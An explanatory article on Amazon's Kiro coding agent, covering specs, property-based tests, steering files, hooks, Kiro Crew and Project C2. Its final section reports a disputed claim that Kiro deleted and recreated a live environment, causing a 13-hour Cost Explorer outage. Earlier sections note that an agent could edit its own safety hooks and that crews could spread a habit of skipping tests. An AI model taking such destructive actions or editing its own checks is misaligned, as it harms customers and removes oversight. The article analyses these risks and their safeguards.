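Many developers work with coding agents by chatting until the program seems right, a practice called vibe coding. According to *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026), the main drawback is that the developer's intentions are lost with the chat session, so colleagues can't review them and later agents can't read them. In Kiro, the agent can first write a spec, made up of requirements, a design and a task list, and then write the code from it.

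### From a prompt to working code

Suppose the retailer's developers type "let staff refund part of an order". The agent expands this into requirements with acceptance criteria, which are conditions that the finished feature must meet. Kiro's *Feature Specs* sets out the format, in which each criterion names a situation and the behaviour that must follow. One for refunds might read:

> IF a refund would bring the total refunded on an order above the amount paid, THEN THE SYSTEM SHALL reject the refund and show the amount still refundable.

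The developers can correct this before the agent goes any further. For example, someone might point out that the shop never refunds delivery charges.

Next, the agent writes a design describing the parts of the program and how they interact. It might propose storing a running total of refunds for each order. It then produces a task list, such as adding the total to the database, writing the check and building the screen for staff. Developers can edit both documents too. When they start the work, Kiro runs independent tasks at the same time, according to Kiro's *Specs*. The agents could build the check and the screen in parallel once the total was in the database.

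Kiro also offers an optional check for mistakes in the requirements. According to Kiro's *Requirements analysis*, a language model translates each requirement into formal logic several times, and a solver groups the translations that mean the same thing. If the translations fall into two or three groups, the requirement is probably ambiguous, and the developer gets a question with two possible answers. For a requirement about refunds, the question might be whether "the amount paid" includes gift cards. If the translations differ too much, the tool discards them and the developer has to reword the requirement.

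The solver then looks for contradictions and gaps. In one of Amazon's examples, one rule puts an order on backorder when stock runs out, but another forbids all backorders.

### Testing a rule with many inputs

The refund requirement implies a property, a statement that must hold for every input. For any order and any series of refund requests, the total refunded must never exceed the amount paid. Kiro can turn a property like this into a test. Slightly simplified, and with amounts in cents, it might look like this:

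```
@given(paid=integers(1, 10000), requests=lists(integers(1, 10000)))
def test_total_refunded(paid, requests):
    order = Order(paid)
    for amount in requests:
        order.request_refund(amount)
        assert order.total_refunded <= paid
```

In the first line, Hypothesis, a Python testing library, generates an order and a list of refund requests. The last line states the property.

Suppose the agent's code compares each refund request with the amount paid but doesn't subtract earlier refunds. A developer might check that a $40 refund on a $100 order succeeds and that a $120 refund fails. The faulty code would pass both checks. The generated test would soon include a case such as a $70 refund followed by a $55 refund on a $100 order, and the code would pay out $125.

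If each test made two refund requests, with the order amount and both refund amounts drawn evenly from the same range, about one test in six would expose the fault. Hypothesis runs 100 cases in Amazon's worked example in Kiro's *Does your code match your spec?*, and the chance that 100 such tests would all miss the fault is about one in 80 million. Hypothesis then simplifies the failing case as far as it can, a process called shrinking. It would probably end with an order of one cent and two refunds of one cent each, which would make the cause obvious.

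Random tests can still miss rarer faults. If a fault affects one input in 10,000, 100 random tests have a 99% chance of missing it. Amazon gives a more favourable example in Kiro's *Property-Based Testing Caught a Security Bug I Never Would Have Found*, where the 75th generated test found a fault in code for storing access keys.

A bigger worry is that a single misunderstanding could affect the code, the property and the instructions for generating inputs, because the agent writes all three. If the agent assumed that staff refund each order only once, it might generate only one request per order, and the faulty code would always pass. Kiro's *Correctness with Property-based tests* acknowledges that a test of the wrong property can pass while the program misbehaves. The tests are optional by default, and as of August 2026 Kiro offered them only in the desktop editor.

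### Steering files and hooks

Developers can use steering files for instructions that apply to every feature. Kiro's *Steering* describes three basic files, which cover the product's purpose, its technology and the layout of its code. The agent receives these in every interaction by default. A team can set other files to load only when relevant, for example when the agent edits the payment code.

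Like plain-language restrictions in Nova Act, steering files influence the agent's behaviour but can't guarantee it. They also don't load automatically for custom agents, which developers set up for particular jobs. Kiro's *Steering* guide for its Crew product suggests the instruction "ask before deleting anything", but a developer who relied on it might not realise that a custom agent had never loaded it.

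Hooks are more dependable. A hook is an action that Kiro takes automatically after a certain event. In the example from Kiro's *Hooks*, each time the agent saves a TypeScript file, a hook runs a program that finds and fixes common mistakes. The retailer could use another hook to run the refund tests whenever the refund code changes. Hooks can also block a tool call unless a condition is met.

A hook can either run a command or send the agent another prompt. Only the command runs regardless of the model's output. The agent can also create hooks on request, so a company that relies on a hook for safety should make sure the agent can't edit it.

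### Whether specs make code more reliable

Amazon promises on Kiro's home page, *Move beyond AI coding to agentic engineering*, that with specs "you ship maintainable code that matches what you specified". Marc Brooker, an AWS vice president, argues in *Kiro and the future of AI spec-driven software development* that a spec helps people agree on what a program is for, gives the agent something to check its work against, and keeps decisions from getting lost as the program grows.

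Brooker's own demonstration supports the last point better than the others. He had Kiro build a puzzle game, but its "Auto Solve" button started a new game instead of solving the current one. He added two lines to the requirements, and the agent corrected the code. The spec hadn't prevented the mistake, but it now recorded the correction, so later changes were less likely to undo it.

Amazon reports no proper test of specs in its posts promoting them. Such a test would give developers the same tasks and model, randomly assign half of them to use specs, and count the faults. The nearest evidence Amazon cites is about vague prompts. According to Kiro's summary, when Larbi and colleagues (2025) made clear prompts ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, models' success on the first attempt fell by 20% to 40%. Yang and colleagues (2025) found that results from incomplete prompts were about twice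 as likely to get worse when the model or the prompt changed. This is good evidence that unclear instructions do harm, but weaker evidence for Kiro, because a developer could also put the missing details in an ordinary prompt.

Much of the independent research describes how people use specs. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* gathered 470,795 spec files from 73,030 public code repositories and separately counted 98,574 files from Kiro. Almost all the spec files dated from 2025 or later, so developers have taken up the method, but the counts don't measure whether their programs have fewer faults. *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) compares the workflows of Kiro and two competitors, Spec Kit and Tessl, and argues that planning in stages gives better results than asking for code in one prompt. Neither tests Kiro against ordinary prompting.

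Amazon has also published figures on its own staff, which 智东西's *AWS连甩AI开发新品！几分钟把代码变应用，团队共享智能体记忆，神经符号AI揪出近800个Bug* (2026) reports from the re:Invent conference. In Amazon's retail business, developers who added AI tools but kept their old habits became 10% to 30% more productive. Among teams that reorganised their code and built ways for agents to check their own work, the median team released code four times as often. Because these teams changed many things at once, the figures don't isolate the effect of specs, and release frequency doesn't measure reliability. Kathy Kam, Kiro's head of engineering, seems to prefer other measures. *One engineer, 50 agents* (Doerrfeld, 2026), which draws on an interview with her, advises tracking how often teams have to reverse a change or repeat a prompt, because developers can game counts of code.

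Critics often object that specs are too slow for small changes, such as correcting a spelling mistake on a button, and Amazon largely accepts this. Developers can still use ordinary chat in Kiro, and Amazon advises against using feature specs for exploratory coding or for bug fixes, which have their own type of spec. For features that the team already understands well, Quick Spec produces all three documents without stopping for approval. This saves time but removes the pauses in which a person could catch a mistake.

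The more serious objection is that a wrong spec yields wrong code. If the requirement should have excluded delivery charges and nobody noticed, the agent would build the wrong feature and the generated tests would pass. Amazon can reasonably reply that a mistake is easier to spot in one sentence than in hundreds of lines of code, and that the optional analysis catches contradictions, but this defense depends on somebody reading the spec carefully. Amazon concedes that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user", yet Kiro lets developers have a language model answer the clarifying questions for them.

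Careful reading gets harder as the number of agents grows. Kam told Doerrfeld that one engineer on her team may run up to 50 at a time. If each agent finished one task an hour, the engineer would have just over a minute to review each result. Kam's answer is to put more effort into planning and to scrutinize most closely the decisions that are hard to reverse.

### Kiro Crews and Project Code Confidence

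In August 2026 AWS released Kiro Crew, an open-source workspace for running several agents on long jobs. InfoQ's *AWS Open Sources Kiro Crew for Asynchronous Coding Agents* (2026) lists investigating incidents and sorting support tickets among the workspace's uses. The agents in a crew can have different roles. In a demonstration that 智东西 describes, one agent checked for new problem reports every five minutes, and another assigned the work and tracked its progress.

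On 30 November AWS added a version for teams, Shared Kiro Crew, which some press reports call Kiro Crews. Agents in a shared crew have a common memory of facts and preferences, and common skills, which are editable instructions for recurring jobs. If one developer tells an agent that refund tests must include gift cards, the agents can apply this when working for others on the team. An engineer starting a shift can also pick up an investigation without repeating what a colleague and the agent have already tried.

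Bad lessons can spread the same way. A developer in a hurry might tell an agent to skip a slow test, and the crew might treat this as the team's normal practice. *AWS Launches Shared Kiro Crew for Coding Teams* (Lojo, 2026) explains that teams can let the crew write and revise skills automatically, and that everyone in the crew can see its sessions. Kiro's web version is more restrictive. When it learns from code reviews, it uses only comments from the person who created the task.

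Project Code Confidence, also called Project C2, is a separate AWS service that looks for faults that ordinary tests rarely trigger. Suppose two employees each refund $60 on the same $100 order at the same moment. Both requests may read the running total as zero before either updates it, and the shop would pay out $120. Programmers call this a race condition. The refund test above would miss it because it makes its requests one after another. If each request has three steps (read the total, pay, update the total), two requests can interleave in 20 ways and ten requests in more than 10^24 ways, which is too many for any test suite to try.

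According to *At re:Invent, AWS accelerates agentic coding with mathematical bug-hunting tools* (Wheatley, 2026), the service uses a language model to work out from the code and its documentation what the program is supposed to do. It then uses tools such as the Lean proof checker to try to prove that the code will do this in every case. If it finds a case where the code seems to fail, it runs a real test to confirm the fault, rates how serious it is and suggests a fix.

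*Project C2* (Brooker, 2026) reports that AWS tried the method on 22 popular open-source projects, found over 800 bugs and shared fixes with the projects' maintainers. One bug was in a data store used in payment systems and could have caused customers to be charged twice. Confirming each fault with a test is a strength because it filters out many of the language model's false alarms. It doesn't help when the model misreads the program's purpose, so that the service never looks for certain faults.

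Brooker says the bugs' effects range from losing a few bits of data to taking a whole system offline, so the total is hard to interpret without knowing how many were serious. He also claims the service finds bugs that the most advanced AI models miss. To show this, AWS would need to run those models on the same 22 projects and compare the results. Only selected customers have access so far.

### The Cost Explorer outage

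In December 2025 an outage hit Cost Explorer, the AWS service that shows customers their spending. The Financial Times, citing four people, reported in early 2026 that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on, which interrupted the service for 13 hours in a region in China.

Amazon published a reply the next day. It confirmed that there had been an interruption but blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI".

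| Question | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| When did it happen? | December 2025 | December 2025 |
| Where? | One region in China | One of its 39 regions, which it did not name |
| How long did it last? | 13 hours | "Brief" |
| What caused it? | Kiro's decision to delete the environment | A role with the wrong permissions |
| Was there a second event? | Yes | No second event affected AWS |

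Both sides agree on the date and that the outage affected only one region. Amazon also said that computing, storage and databases kept working and that no customers had contacted it about the outage. The harm was probably small, since customers who can't see their bills for a few hours can still run their websites. Amazon's description of the outage as "brief" is harder to reconcile with the reported 13 hours, and Amazon gave no figure for how long it lasted.

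The public evidence doesn't settle the main dispute, which is over Kiro's part in the outage. In its reply, Amazon denies that AI was the cause, but it doesn't name Kiro or say whether the environment was deleted, or by whom or what. The newspaper's account is more specific, but outsiders can't question its sources. Amazon has an obvious interest in protecting a product it sells.

But the outage could have been both a user error and an agent error. If the Financial Times is right, someone gave the agent permission to delete the environment, and the agent then made a bad decision to use it. Either narrower permissions or a better decision would have prevented the outage.

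Amazon argues that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or a manual change. The permissions would have allowed it, but that doesn't mean a human engineer would have been as likely to delete a working environment. Companies often give experienced staff broad permissions because they trust them to recognise a drastic step. An agent that inherits those permissions may not have the same judgement.

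Amazon responded with several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems, the ones customers use. This was sensible because it would help under either explanation. The new requirement also suggests that one person's approval had previously been enough, at least for some systems.

Press reports of a March 2026 engineering meeting at Amazon about recent outages need similar care. Amazon has had other AI coding tools, including Q Developer, so the meeting is evidence against Kiro only if the failures discussed there involved Kiro.

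Kiro's specs and generated tests would probably not have prevented the Cost Explorer outage. They check whether new code does what the team asked for, but the Financial Times reported that the agent took a destructive action on a live system. A steering file telling the agent to ask before deleting anything might have helped, if the agent had followed it. A hook could have blocked the command, if the hook's author had anticipated it. Denying the agent permission to delete would have prevented the deletion even if the agent had attempted it.

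Kiro's engineers now use an agent to investigate faults in the live service. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, reports that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read information, and that the team can put controls on the calls that take action. During one incident in the middle of the night, the agent produced a diagnosis in under 14 minutes and left the engineer on duty to decide what to do.
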